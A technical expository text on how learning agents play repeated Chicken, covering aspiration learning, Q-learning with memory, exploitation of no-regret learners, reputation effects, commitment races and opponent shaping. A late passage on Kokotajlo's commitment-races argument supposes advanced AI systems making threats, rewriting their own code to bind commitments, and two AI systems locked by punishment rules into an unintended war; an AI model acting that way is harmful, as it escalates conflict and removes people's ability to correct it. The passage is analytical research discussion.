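This differs from Cross learning in round 3. Row's win makes Row more likely to go Straight, as before. But Column, who yielded, becomes less likely to yield again, even though −2 was the best it could get against Straight. Fixed roles can't last when the yielding player's payoff falls below its aspiration every round. If every stimulus had full strength and l were 1, both players would follow win-stay, lose-shift exactly.

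### Two kinds of resting state

Macy and Flache describe two ways in which such a pair can come to rest. In a self-reinforcing equilibrium, both players are certain of their actions and both are satisfied, so neither changes. Which outcomes qualify depends on the aspiration level:

| Both players' aspiration | Outcomes that satisfy both |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | None |
| Between −2 and 0 | Mutual swerving |
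| Between −4 and −2 | Mutual swerving and both assignments of fixed roles |
| Below −4 | All four, including a crash every round |

The bottom row shows how endless crashing can be a rest point. A player whose aspiration is below −4 is satisfied with a crash and becomes more likely to go Straight again, so it may never learn that yielding gives a higher payoff. An aspiration of −4 gives the stimuli 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0, which are the rescaled rewards used earlier for Cross learning. Cross learners are therefore aspiration learners who are satisfied with any outcome better than a crash.

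In a self-correcting equilibrium, players keep getting both good and bad surprises, and these cancel on average. To find it for an aspiration of −1, let both players swerve with probability x. The encouragement from mutual swerving and the discouragement from yielding cancel exactly, which leaves the effects of winning and of crashing. They balance when

(2/3)x²(1 − x) = (1 − x)³,

so x is about 0.55. A pair in this state crashes in 20% of rounds, and each player averages −1.06, worse than the −0.67 of the mixed equilibrium. Yet it is stable in a way the mixed equilibrium is not for naive learners. A shared displacement dies out, and so does a difference between the two players, because the one who yields more often is also disappointed more often. (Macy and Flache's original definition would also have admitted saddles. Izquierdo and colleagues added the requirement of stability.)

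The Prisoner's Dilemma that Macy and Flache studied most has T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, with an aspiration of 2. In its self-correcting equilibrium, each player cooperates 37% of the time. Swapping the values of P and S turns the game into Chicken and raises that rate to 50%, because mutual defection is now the most disappointing outcome.

### How a lucky run locks in

On average, the players move back toward the self-correcting equilibrium, so they can reach mutual swerving only by chance. Suppose both swerve with probability 0.99, still with an aspiration of −1 and l = 0.5. In 98% of rounds both swerve, and each probability rises by about 0.002. In most other rounds one player goes Straight, and its probability of swerving drops to 0.66 while the other's drops to 0.83. These drops are large enough to make the average change negative. But each round of joint swerving makes the next more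 likely, so some runs of joint swerving never end. Flache and Macy (2002) call this "stochastic collusion", a random walk into a self-reinforcing cooperative equilibrium. Equations that track only the average motion, like those used for naive learners, don't capture it.

When aspirations lie between −2 and 0, Izquierdo and colleagues' results imply that the pair will eventually settle on mutual swerving with probability 1. "Eventually" can be a very long time, though. During a run of joint swerving, each player's remaining chance of going Straight shrinks by the same factor every round, so the probability that the run lasts forever is a product that can be calculated. For two players who now swerve with probability 0.9, it is:

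| Aspiration | Learning rate 0.5 | Learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.8 | 53% | 4% |
| −1 | 29% | 0.2% |
| −0.2 | 0.04% | practically zero |

A modest aspiration helps because it makes a payoff of 0 more satisfying, so the habit of swerving forms faster. An aspiration below −2, however, makes fixed roles satisfactory too. Fast learning helps even more. At the self-correcting equilibrium for an aspiration of −1, the chance that an unbroken run of joint swerving starts in the next round is about 1 in 520 with a learning rate of l = 0.5, and roughly 1 in 27 trillion with l = 0.1. Fast learners can also reach mutual cooperation another way, because a single crash makes them much more likely to swerve.

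Simulations show the same dependence on learning speed. Macy and Flache found that in some of their experiments every run locked into mutual cooperation. Izquierdo and colleagues ran the Prisoner's Dilemma just described 1,000 times at each of two learning rates. With l = 0.5, nearly all players were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. With l = 1/16, they were still clustered around the self-correcting equilibrium after more than two million rounds. Payoffs also affect the outcome. In *Dynamic Simulation of the Game of Chicken*, where players learned by storing the previous outcome, changing the temptation or the mutual loss drastically altered the chance of locking in at the cooperative state.

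Mistakes undo the lock-in. When Izquierdo and colleagues made players choose the wrong action once in 1,000 rounds, pairs with l = 0.5 occasionally fell out of mutual cooperation and soon returned. Pairs with l = 0.25 usually took much longer to return. Mistakes did more damage when aspirations were low. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual defection was also satisfactory, pairs that started out 90% cooperative locked into cooperation about 70% of the time without mistakes. With rare mistakes, the long-run outcome appeared to be mutual defection, because one wrong move could end cooperation but not defection.

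Chicken is less one-sided, because a single mistake can start a move from mutual swerving to fixed roles or the reverse. With an aspiration of −3 and l = 0.5, if one player in a swerving pair goes Straight by mistake, that player's probability of swerving falls from 1 to 0.5. If the winner under fixed roles swerves by mistake, the winner's probability of swerving rises from 0 to 0.375. One mistake is enough because the other player swerves and is satisfied in both cases.

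### When aspirations adapt

In *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (Tanabe and Masuda, 2018), each player moves its aspiration a fraction h of the way toward its latest payoff. If nobody makes mistakes, players can become satisfied with a bad outcome. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs that began with low aspirations settled into mutual defection, and their aspirations converged to P, the payoff for mutual defection.

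Occasional mistakes led the players out of mutual defection. When one player cooperated by accident, the other received T, and within a few rounds both aspired to more than P, found mutual defection disappointing and began to cooperate. This worked only if aspirations adapted slowly enough. With T = 5, P = 2 and S = 0, the adaptation rate h had to be below about 0.18.

The same rule can be applied to fixed roles in Chicken. Suppose Row has grown used to −2 and Column to 1, h is 0.1, and each player always switches after a disappointing payoff. In round 1 Column swerves by mistake:

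| Round | Row | Column | Row's aspiration afterwards | Column's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swerve | Swerve (mistake) | −1.80 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Swerve | Straight | −1.82 | 0.91 |
| 3 | Straight | Straight | −2.04 | 0.42 |
| 4 | Swerve | Swerve | −1.83 | 0.38 |
| 5 | Swerve | Straight | −1.85 | 0.44 |
| 6 | Straight | Straight | −2.07 | just below 0 |
| 7 | Swerve | Swerve | −1.86 | just below 0 |

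After receiving 0 once, Row is no longer content with −2 and resists. The crashes lower Column's aspiration until Column is content with 0, and from round 7 both keep swerving. A mistake by Row instead of Column leads to the same result one round later. A pair that already swerves recovers from a mistake within two rounds, so under this rule a single mistake leads to mutual swerving but doesn't end it. Two players used to crashing reach mutual swerving in two stages. The first to swerve by accident finds −2 better than −4 and keeps yielding, and a later mistake then disrupts these fixed roles. These results require players who react strongly to small disappointments. A less sensitive Row might get used to −2 again before resisting.

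Izquierdo and colleagues summarise earlier theoretical work on aspiration learners with some inertia, a bias toward repeating their latest action. Mutual cooperation was a common long-run outcome for these learners in Chicken, the stag hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in certain settings it was the only one.

### Putting the last round into a Q-table

The Q-learners in the earlier sections kept one estimate for Swerve and one for Straight. A Q-learner with memory keeps a pair of estimates for each state, and the simplest useful state is the outcome of the last round. There are four such outcomes, so the table has eight entries. After taking action a in state s, receiving payoff r and arriving in state s′, the learner updates one of them:

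Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + δ · max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)],

where α is the step size and the maximum is over the two actions b available in the new state. The term with δ is what makes conditional cooperation learnable. If Row goes Straight after a round of mutual swerving and Column retaliates, the payoff from the crash first lowers the estimates for the state in which Row has just won. The next time Row tries Straight after mutual swerving, that lower value counts against it. A learner without memory cannot link the two rounds.

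A learner with memory is still naive. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) describes each player as facing, at any moment, a stationary environment consisting of the game and the opponent's current strategy. When players remember past moves, that environment includes the opponent's reactions to them.

Suppose the other player follows win-stay, lose-shift and δ is 0.9. The total discounted values for a learner who follows the same strategy from the next round on are:

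| What happened last round | Swerve now | Straight now |
|---|---|---|
| Both swerved | 0 | −2.6 |
| The learner won | −5.6 | −4 |
| The learner yielded | −5.6 | −4 |
| They crashed | 0 | −2.6 |

In every row, the action that win-stay, lose-shift prescribes has the higher value. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* that a strategy is stable under ε-greedy learning if each action it prescribes is strictly the best reply in every state, meaning that nearby Q-tables converge to the strategy's values. In ε-greedy learning, a player takes the action with the higher estimated value, except for a small probability ε of choosing at random. In Chicken, win-stay, lose-shift meets this condition when exploration is rare and δ exceeds 1/2, the threshold found earlier.

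Geng and colleagues' example is the donation game, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other b. Patient players in this game can sustain win-stay, lose-shift. They can also sustain grim trigger, in which a player defects forever after a defection, but it becomes unstable when players are very patient and explore little. Tit-for-tat is never a resting point. In Chicken, grim trigger isn't one either, because after a crash both players would have to keep crashing, and either could gain by swerving.

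Fixed roles remain stable at any δ, so memory adds mutual swerving to the stable outcomes without removing the others. Which outcome two learners reach depends on how they start.

*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes one way two learners who always make the same move as each other can reach mutual cooperation. For a while they defect after mutual cooperation and cooperate after mutual defection. In Chicken this would mean swerving together in one round and crashing in the next. Each crash lowers the estimate for going Straight after mutual swerving, which falls toward −21 at δ = 0.9. Once it drops below the estimate for Swerve, both players keep swerving, and their strategy is now win-stay, lose-shift. The starting estimates must satisfy several conditions, and in the paper's experiments learners who violated any one of them did not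 reach this strategy.

### What Kimbrough and Lu found in Chicken

Kimbrough and Lu (2005), in *Simple reinforcement learning agents*, let pairs of Q-learners with this kind of memory play Chicken. The payoffs were R = 2, T = 2 + d, S = d and P = 0, with d between 0 and 2, so raising d increased the payoffs for both winning and yielding. The learners had a step size of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.95. For each value of d, Kimbrough and Lu did 100 runs of 200,000 rounds and recorded the last 100 rounds of each run. Some pairs explored at a constant rate of 1%. Others started with softmax exploration at a falling temperature and switched to the constant 1% rate once the temperature was close to zero.

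| d | Both swerve (constant / falling exploration) | Exactly one swerves | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% / 94% | 4% / 4% | 2% / 2% |
| 0.75 | 65% / 88% | 33% / 11% | 2% / 2% |
| 1 | 17% / 13% | 82% / 86% | 1% / 1% |
| 1.5 | 1% / 1% | 98% / 98% | 1% / 1% |

Outcomes change from mutual swerving to unequal payoffs as d rises past about 1, the point above which T + S exceeds 2R. Kimbrough and Lu conclude that total payoff predicts the results of repeated play better than Nash equilibrium does.

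That describes the results well but doesn't explain them, since each learner responds only to its own payoffs. The threat of punishment can't explain where the change occurs either. Against win-stay, lose-shift, a player who goes Straight gains d at once and loses 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 in the following crash. Mutual swerving was therefore stable up to d = 1.9, yet the learners had mostly abandoned it by d = 1. On Nowak's scale, u + v is 0.75 for both the matrix with payoffs 1, 0, −2 and −4 and Kimbrough and Lu's game with d = 0.75. The comparison is loose because the matrix has a smaller temptation and a higher payoff for yielding.

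When exactly one player swerves in a round, the pair may have fixed roles or may be taking turns. To find out which, Kimbrough and Lu ran another 100 pairs with d = 1 and falling exploration. Ten pairs alternated between the two unequal outcomes, 13 cycled through both of them and mutual swerving, 76 converged on a single outcome, and one had no clear pattern. Kimbrough and Lu do not break down the 76 by outcome, but the main experiment allows a rough estimate. Mutual swerving made up 13% of outcomes there, and the three-way cycles would account for about 4 points of that. If the two batches were alike, roughly nine pairs in 100 always swerved and about two-thirds had fixed roles. The alternating patterns were quite stable and recovered quickly from small disturbances. Giving the players a memory of two rounds instead of one led to broadly similar results across all the games in the study.

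### Cooperation that survives exploration

Mutual swerving can last because each player punishes the other for going Straight, or because the players have stopped trying Straight. A high rate of swerving is consistent with both explanations. To distinguish them, one can make a player go Straight and observe how the other responds, or raise the exploration rate.

Kimbrough and Lu's players kept exploring 1% of the time. Two players who always swerved except when exploring would crash only when both explored in the same round, about once in 10,000 rounds. At d = 0.5, Kimbrough and Lu's players crashed in 2% of rounds. Win-stay, lose-shift would produce about that many crashes, since each lone deviation leads to one. This is only suggestive, because a few runs with a different pattern could account for part of the figure. At d = 1.5, crashes occurred about as often as a yielding player would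 explore, which fits a pattern where one player yields, the other doesn't, and neither enforces these roles.

Geng and colleagues found the opposite case among learners without memory. In the donation game, defecting is always better for the individual, yet two ε-greedy learners with optimistic starting estimates can cooperate most of the time, but only if ε is below 1 − √(c/b). When b is four times c, they must explore less than half the time. While they cooperate, they rarely try defecting, so their estimate for defecting rises slowly. When it overtakes the estimate for cooperating, both defect, the estimate for defecting drops sharply, and they return to cooperating. Geng and colleagues call the result a pseudo-equilibrium because it depends on too little exploration and on biased estimates.

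Something similar is possible in Chicken. The same kind of calculation can be done for two learners without memory who learn in small steps, explore 2% of the time, and have estimates that stay identical. It gives a state in which they deliberately choose Straight in only about one round in 400. Neither is punishing the other, and nothing prevents one from exploiting the other if their estimates drift apart.

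In *Learned Collusion*, Compte (2023) notes that learners without memory cannot sustain collusion once experimentation dies away, and that they then need to condition on what the others did. If experimentation continues, they may cooperate for long periods, but they can also fall into a "Q-trap". In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both estimates are then so low that the players mostly defect, and they escape only if both happen to try cooperating at about the same time. Compte's remedy is a built-in bias toward cooperating. A moderate bias makes the traps rarer and shorter, so each player may have a selfish reason to adopt one, but a very strong bias would leave a player open to exploitation by an unbiased learner.

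*On the Emergence of Cooperation* (2022) studied learners with memory in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, holding exploration constant at rates between 1% and 10%. Cooperative strategies still took over in part of the parameter range, so this kind of cooperation doesn't depend on exploration ending. The boundary of that part could be predicted from the dynamics of grim trigger.

Stochastic collusion among aspiration learners is closer to the pseudo-equilibrium. A player who is almost certain to swerve rarely tries Straight, and so rarely learns that it would increase the payoff by 1. A disappointed partner retaliates somewhat by becoming less willing to swerve, but this retaliation is slow and weak when the learning rate is low.

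### People, and learners that choose whole strategies

Human pairs behave differently from most of these learners. Rapoport and co-authors reported in 1976 that most of their subjects in repeated Chicken quickly settled into taking turns winning. Only 10 of Kimbrough and Lu's 100 pairs of Q-learning agents did so. Kimbrough and Lu point out that Rapoport's study used different payoffs, which may have changed the incentive to alternate, and that their own agents learned the payoffs only by playing. They also suspect that Q-learning leaves out something people bring to the game.

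One possible explanation is the unit of learning. A person who decides to take turns is trying out a plan for many rounds, whereas a Q-learner has to build the same plan from separate table entries. According to a 2001 paper by Erev and Roth, cited by Izquierdo and colleagues, reinforcement models failed to predict human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma because they let players learn about single actions but not about strategies such as tit-for-tat.

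Hanaki, Sethi, Erev and Peterhansl built a model in 2005 in which players reinforce whole repeated-game strategies according to the payoffs those strategies earn. Players therefore avoid the difficult task of inferring each other's strategies. In *Learning With Repeated-Game Strategies* (2014), Ioannou and Romero object that people also learn from payoffs they could have had, as several experiments show.

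In their own model, a player chooses from a set of simple strategies that need at most two internal states, which is enough for tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift. It keeps its chosen strategy for a block of rounds, then estimates which strategy the other player has been using, weighting each candidate according to how many of the latest rounds it can account for. The player reinforces the strategy it used and any other that would have done at least as well against that estimate. Surprising payoffs shorten the blocks, so the player reconsiders sooner.

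In Chicken, pairs of these learners most often ended up with win-stay, lose-shift or grim trigger. Pairs that converged quickly reached mutual swerving, while those that converged very slowly ended in non-cooperative outcomes. Turn-taking was the most frequent result in Battle of the Sexes. Grim trigger's punishment in Chicken is a crash that neither player should want to prolong, but two players who both use it and never deviate never crash. They get 0 every round, as they would with win-stay, lose-shift, so learners that judge a strategy by its average payoff have no reason to drop grim trigger.

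Ioannou and Romero had earlier compared learning models with human play in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Battle of the Sexes, Stag Hunt and Chicken. Models that learned over whole strategies matched human play substantially more closely than the same models learning over single actions.

Such learners can keep cooperating without settling on one strategy. Geng and colleagues let agents in the donation game choose among strategies that respond to the other player's last move. The population started from a random mixture and moved through constant defection and tit-for-tat to a generous form of tit-for-tat. It then cycled among that strategy, unconditional cooperation and a reversed tit-for-tat that defects against cooperators, while the rate of cooperation stayed close to 100%.

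## Why a player who never yields can beat a learner

Learning normally helps a player by leading to better replies to the opponent, but in Chicken it can help the opponent more. Suppose Row always goes Straight. A learner facing Row comes to swerve, because swerving gives the learner −2 and going Straight gives −4. Row then gets 1 per round, the highest payoff in the game.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained how a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice, for example by making one of his own options worse. A buyer wants a house that is worth $20,000 to him, and the seller knows this. If the buyer announces that he will pay no more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the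 house is worth to him, so the seller can believe the refusal and does best to accept $16,000, if she prefers that to no sale.

The tactic works only if the seller learns of the bet and cannot undo it. Schelling points out that the seller might pay the third party a small sum to cancel it. In Chicken, the usual example is a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. Players who know each other only from their past moves cannot show a commitment in advance like this. Row can only keep playing Straight, and Column learns of the commitment from the crashes that happen when both play Straight.

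### The Stackelberg payoff

A player's Stackelberg payoff is what it gets by publicly committing to a strategy when the other player then chooses a best reply. The commitment can be to a probability. If Row commits to swerving with probability p, there are two cases:

- If p is below 2/3, Column swerves and Row gets 1 − p.
- If p is above 2/3, Column goes Straight and Row gets −4 + 2p, which is at most −2.

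Row does best by never yielding (p = 0), which gives a Stackelberg payoff of 1. In any game of Chicken, each player's Stackelberg payoff is T, the payoff for not yielding when the other player yields, so the two players cannot both get it.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that Row needs to know only that Column is a no-regret learner. A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, against the same opposing moves. A no-regret learner's average regret per round goes to zero. If Row always goes Straight, Column's best single action is Swerve, and each crash adds 2 to Column's regret. The share of rounds that end in a crash must therefore go to zero, whichever no-regret algorithm Column uses. With 100 crashes in 10,000 rounds, for example, Row averages 0.95 per round.

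Deng and colleagues prove that a player can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg payoff against any no-regret learner that has no weakly dominated action, and that it cannot get more in the long run if the learner has only two actions. If the learner has three or more, the player can sometimes get more by exploiting common learning algorithms. In Chicken, the Stackelberg payoff is T, the highest payoff in the game, so never yielding is the best strategy against such a learner. The guarantee depends on facing a single learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a counterexample with two learners, in which the committed player gets strictly less than its Stackelberg payoff.

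### When teaching by crashing pays

These results concern long-run averages, so they ignore the cost of the early crashes. That cost matters to a player who discounts the future. Suppose Column yields permanently after n crashes. Row gets −4 in each of the first n rounds and 1 in every later round, for a discounted average of

−4(1 − δⁿ) + δⁿ = −4 + 5δⁿ.

If Row would otherwise have yielded in every round for −2, teaching pays when δⁿ > 0.4. If the two would otherwise have swerved together for 0, it pays only when δⁿ > 0.8. For any Chicken payoffs, the thresholds are (S − P)/(T − P) and (R − P)/(T − P). The table gives the largest number of crashes that Row can profitably go through:

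| Row's discount factor | Instead of always yielding | Instead of mutual swerving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 17 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 91 | 22 |

The number of crashes needed to make Column yield depends on how Column learns. Suppose Column keeps an estimate of each action's payoff and moves it a tenth of the way toward every new payoff. Column has been winning, so its estimate for Straight is 1, and it correctly values yielding at −2. After n consecutive crashes, the estimate for Straight is −4 + 5 × 0.9ⁿ, which falls below −2 at the ninth crash. Teaching this learner gives Row an average of −0.85 if δ = 0.95, which is better than yielding from the start, but −2.84 if δ = 0.85, which is worse.

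The learner's formula has the same form as Row's, with 1 − α in place of δ, where α is the learner's step size. Apart from rounding to whole crashes, teaching therefore beats yielding when δ is greater than 1 − α, meaning that Row discounts future payoffs more slowly than Column discounts its past wins. A fast learner is easy to exploit, but teaching a slow one may take so many crashes that Row does better by yielding.

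A fictitious player, who chooses moves based on the frequency of Row's past moves, takes longer to start yielding if Row has often swerved before. If it has seen Row only swerve, 100 times in a row, it keeps going Straight until it has crashed at least 50 times. Even with δ = 0.95, Row cannot profit from holding out that long. A player who intends never to yield therefore has a reason to start early, before the other player has seen it swerve many times.

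Biologists describe a similar advantage among species that exchange services. Under the Red King effect, the species that evolves more slowly gets the larger share of the benefits, while under the Red Queen effect the faster one does. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) presents a model in which changes in rewards, payoffs or the number of partners can turn one effect into the other. Slower learning does not always win in Chicken either, since the faster of two gradual learners wins if both start out too willing to swerve.

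### Opponents who suspect a commitment

Column may also reason about what kind of player Row is. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, study a long-lived player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once after seeing all the earlier rounds. If these opponents assign any positive probability to the long-lived player always using its Stackelberg strategy, then a very patient long-lived player gets almost its Stackelberg payoff or more in every Nash equilibrium.

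In Chicken, an opponent goes Straight only if it thinks the probability that Row will go Straight is at most 1/3. If Row then does go Straight, by Bayes' rule the opponent's probability that Row is committed to always going Straight at least triples. If that probability starts at 1%, it rises to at least 3%, 9%, 27% and 81% after successive crashes. It cannot triple again, so there can be at most four crashes. With δ = 0.95, Row averages at least 0.07, slightly more than from mutual swerving. Row gets this even if it isn't really committed, as long as it always goes Straight.

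A long-lived Column is harder to convince, because it may accept some crashes to find out whether Row is bluffing. Schmidt (1992), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, extends the result to such opponents in games where the commitment holds the other player to its minimax value. Chicken is one of these games, since a Row who always goes Straight holds Column to −2. The result also requires Row to be sufficiently patient compared with Column. If each player thinks the other may be committed, the advantage goes to the player who is sufficiently more patient, or who seems to the other sufficiently more likely to be committed. If the players are perfectly symmetric, reputation doesn't determine which equilibrium is selected.

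Reputation can also fail if the game may end before the opponent is convinced. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) examines games in which the players' actions can cause a permanent exit. For example, if each crash had a 50% chance of ending the game, Row would have only a 1 in 16 chance of surviving four crashes.

### Bully and Godfather

*Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2002) tested two strategies designed to lead a learner. Bully works out the opponent's best reply to each of its own actions, chooses the action with the highest payoff for itself given that reply, and repeats it forever. In Chicken, this means always going Straight. Godfather aims for an outcome that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves. It does its part as long as the opponent does, and otherwise holds the opponent to its minimax value in the next round. In Chicken,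 Godfather is the same as tit-for-tat.

The payoffs were T = 3.5, R = 3, S = 1.5 and P = 1. The learners were Q-learners with a step size of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, and in 10% of rounds they chose at random. Q0 had no memory, while Q1 remembered its own previous action. Littman and Stone ran every pairing 100 times for 30,000 rounds and averaged the last 5,000:

| Player | Payoff against Q0 | Payoff against Q1 |
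|---|---|---|
| Bully | 3.375 | 3.374 |
| Godfather | 2.849 | 2.948 |
| Q0 | 2.452 | 2.391 |
| Q1 | 2.535 | 2.868 |

Bully's result is what it would earn if the learner swerved whenever it wasn't choosing randomly. Half of the learner's random choices are Straight, so the two crash in 5% of rounds, and Bully earns 0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.375 per round. The learner earns only about 1.48. Together they earn roughly 4.85 per round, compared with 5.90 for Godfather and Q1, so Bully gains less than the learner loses.

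Godfather relies on its opponent having a memory like Q1's, which lets a learner connect a punishment with the move that provoked it. Littman and Stone were surprised that Godfather also did fairly well against Q0, and that two Q1 learners mostly cooperated. Their preliminary explanation is that the Q1 learners cooperate for a while, try defecting, profit briefly, and return to cooperation once the other player has reacted. The cycle repeats every few dozen rounds.

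### When both players try to teach

Bully's success depends on meeting a player that learns. Two Bullies crash in every round and get 1 each. In their slides for *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games*, Stone and Littman sum up the temptation as "Feign stupidity!" and call the learning problem "meta-chicken", in which each player wants to put off learning until the other has given in.

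The experimental payoffs bear this out. Suppose two people must each choose a program to play for them, either Bully or Q1. The first person's payoffs are then roughly:

| First person's program | Other person chooses Q1 | Other person chooses Bully |
|---|---|---|
| **Q1** | 2.87 | 1.48 |
| **Bully** | 3.37 | 1.00 |

These payoffs have the order T > R > S > P, so choosing between the learner and Bully is itself a game of Chicken. It has two pure equilibria, in which one person picks the learner and the other picks Bully, and a mixed equilibrium, in which each person picks Bully slightly more than half the time. In the mixed equilibrium, about 27% of pairs are two Bullies that never stop crashing.

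Littman and Stone suggest that Godfather might be the safer choice, because two Godfathers cooperate. But against Bully, Godfather copies Straight and keeps crashing, earning 1 per round, less than the 1.48 a learner gets by giving in.

A player who intends only to learn still teaches, because its actions affect what the other player learns. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) illustrate this in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* with a game in which Row has a dominant action, Down. If Row keeps playing Down, Column learns to answer with Left, and Row gets 2 and Column 1. If Row keeps playing Up, which is worse for Row in any single round, Column learns to answer with Right, and Row gets 3 and Column 2. Both players benefit in this game when Row considers how its actions affect what Column learns, but in Chicken, a player who does so may teach the other to yield.

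### Being earlier in logical time

Even without any crashes, a sufficiently thoughtful opponent might predict that Row will never yield. *Logical Time* (Abram Demski, 2018) describes such predictions informally. A chess player imagines moving a bishop, sees that this would lose the game, and chooses another move. The real move depends on the imagined game, so it comes later in "logical time", even though nobody played the imagined game. An agent that predicts another's decision likewise places itself later in logical time than that decision.

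Two agents that try to predict each other are competing to be later, so that each can respond to the other's choice, but Demski notes that in Chicken there is a sense in which a player wants to be earlier. If Column correctly predicts that Row will go Straight, Column's best reply is to swerve. Row benefits because its choice did not depend on a prediction about Column.

*Modal Chicken* gives a simple example with programs that can prove statements about each other before choosing a move. NerveBot never swerves and proves nothing. CarefulBot swerves if it can prove that its opponent won't. When the two meet, CarefulBot proves that NerveBot won't swerve, so it swerves and NerveBot wins.

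Demski also argues that a single round can resemble a repeated game. A player can consider smaller versions of its situation, including the same game between players who have had less time to think, and treat these as earlier rounds. This makes tit-for-tat possible even in a game played only once, but it also leads to the same problem as the folk theorem, which allows too many possible outcomes.

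Citing Shoham and colleagues, Demski says it is hard to separate teaching from learning, and hard to say what pursuing both at once would mean. Some algorithms attempt this by calculating how the opponent will learn. An example in the discussion below the post shows how the distinction fails in Chicken. A learning method could try going Straight, check whether the other player learns to swerve in response, and keep going Straight if so. The method has learned from experience, but against an ordinary learner it ends up as a Bully.

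### Races to commit

If the less responsive player wins, both players have a reason to become unresponsive as soon as possible. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) worries in *The Commitment Races problem* about where this leads for agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences. Such agents make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. The first to commit therefore gains a great deal. "First" here depends on what each agent has learned about the other when it chooses, not on clock time.

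The danger is that both players commit before either knows what the other has done. Schelling described this case for bargainers who negotiate by letter and are bound by an offer as soon as they sign it. If their letters cross, they are bound to incompatible positions and there is no sale. He added that a player known to be unreachable has an advantage, because the other player cannot send a message that stops the commitment.

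In the repeated game, two players who both commit to Straight crash in every round for as long as the commitments last. Suppose each player must choose, without knowing the other's choice, between committing to Straight forever and waiting to see what the other does. If two players who wait end up swerving together, this choice has the same payoffs as the original matrix. In its mixed equilibrium, each player commits with probability 1/3, and both commit in one case out of nine. If two players who wait expect only the original game's mixed-equilibrium payoff of −2/3, each commits with probability 5/11, and both commit in about 21% of cases. Players therefore have less reason to commit now if they trust each other to coordinate well later.

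Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to foresee the disaster and choose better commitments, because the pressure to commit early is also a pressure to commit before thinking carefully. Both agents would benefit from learning more first, but each gains individually by moving sooner. Even if people rarely carry out costly threats, advanced AI systems, which are Kokotajlo's concern, might bind themselves more firmly by changing their own code and might find it easier to make their commitments credible. He is not certain that the problem is a big one. The argument is strongest for agents that always best-respond to a commitment once they learn of it, and Column does not have to be such an agent.

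### Refusing to reward a commitment

Committing to Straight benefits a player only because the other player yields. Suppose Column's policy is to go Straight with probability p against anyone who has made this commitment. Row then gets 1 − 5p on average by committing. If both players would otherwise have swerved and received 0, Column removes Row's incentive to commit once p reaches 1/5.

If Row commits anyway, resisting lowers Column's expected payoff to −2 − 2p, which is −2.4 at p = 1/5, compared with −2 for yielding every time. With a crash payoff of −10, Column would need to resist in only one round out of 11, but its expected loss from resisting would rise from 0.4 to about 0.73 per round.

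Whether the policy benefits Column depends on how many opponents take it into account. Suppose Column resists a quarter of the time, so that Row would get −0.25 by committing. An opponent who examines the policy beforehand will swerve, which gives Column 0 rather than −2, a gain of 2. If the opponent commits without examining it, Column gets −2.5 rather than −2, a loss of 0.5. Column therefore does better with the policy if more than one opponent in five examines it first. If Column resisted every time, as Godfather does, more than half would have to examine it.

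Some learners resist without planning to. A Bush–Mosteller aspiration learner with an aspiration of −1 gets less than it aspires to whether it yields or crashes. Against a player who always goes Straight, its behavior settles, on average, at swerving about 63% of the time. Row then gets −0.83 per round, less than it would from mutual swerving, so stubbornness fails against this learner. Resisting lowers the learner's own average payoff to −2.73.

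This kind of refusal has weaknesses. It cannot deter Row if Row does not know about it, and Row may deliberately avoid learning Column's policy, for the same reason that Schelling's bargainer would rather be out of reach. Once Row has committed irrevocably, Column loses 2 in every further crash, and crashing cannot change Row's behaviour. Column then has a reason to continue only if other opponents are watching or if it has bound itself to resist, which is also a commitment made in advance.

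The players may also disagree about what counts as exploitation. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each decide to punish bullies severely. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different mathematical definition of a reasonable division. When they meet years later, each sees the other's demand as bullying, and their commitments force them into a war that neither intended.

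## Learners that try to steer each other, and when both crash

Always going Straight succeeds against a learning opponent because the opponent learns to swerve. A player can discover this strategy on its own if it accounts for how its behaviour changes what the other player learns, an approach called opponent shaping. Against a naive learner, a shaper usually ends up in the better role. When two shapers play each other, each may expect the other to give way, and they can then crash in every round.

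### How LOLA chooses its next step

The best-known shaping method is LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), which Foerster and co-authors introduced in 2018. It is easiest to follow with two learners that have no memory. Row swerves with probability x and Column with probability y. The payoff matrix gives Row an expected payoff V and Column an expected payoff W:

- V = −4 + 2x + 5y − 3xy
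- W = −4 + 5x + 2y − 3xy

A naive Row follows the gradient ∂V/∂x, the rate at which V changes with x while y stays fixed. This is 2 − 3y, the familiar gain from swerving. A LOLA learner assumes instead that Column is naive and about to take a learning step of its own, from y to y + η(2 − 3x). The look-ahead rate η is the size of the step that Row expects. Row then changes x in the direction that raises V after Column's step. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, splits the resulting gradient into three terms, which in Chicken are

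- the naive term: ∂V/∂x = 2 − 3y
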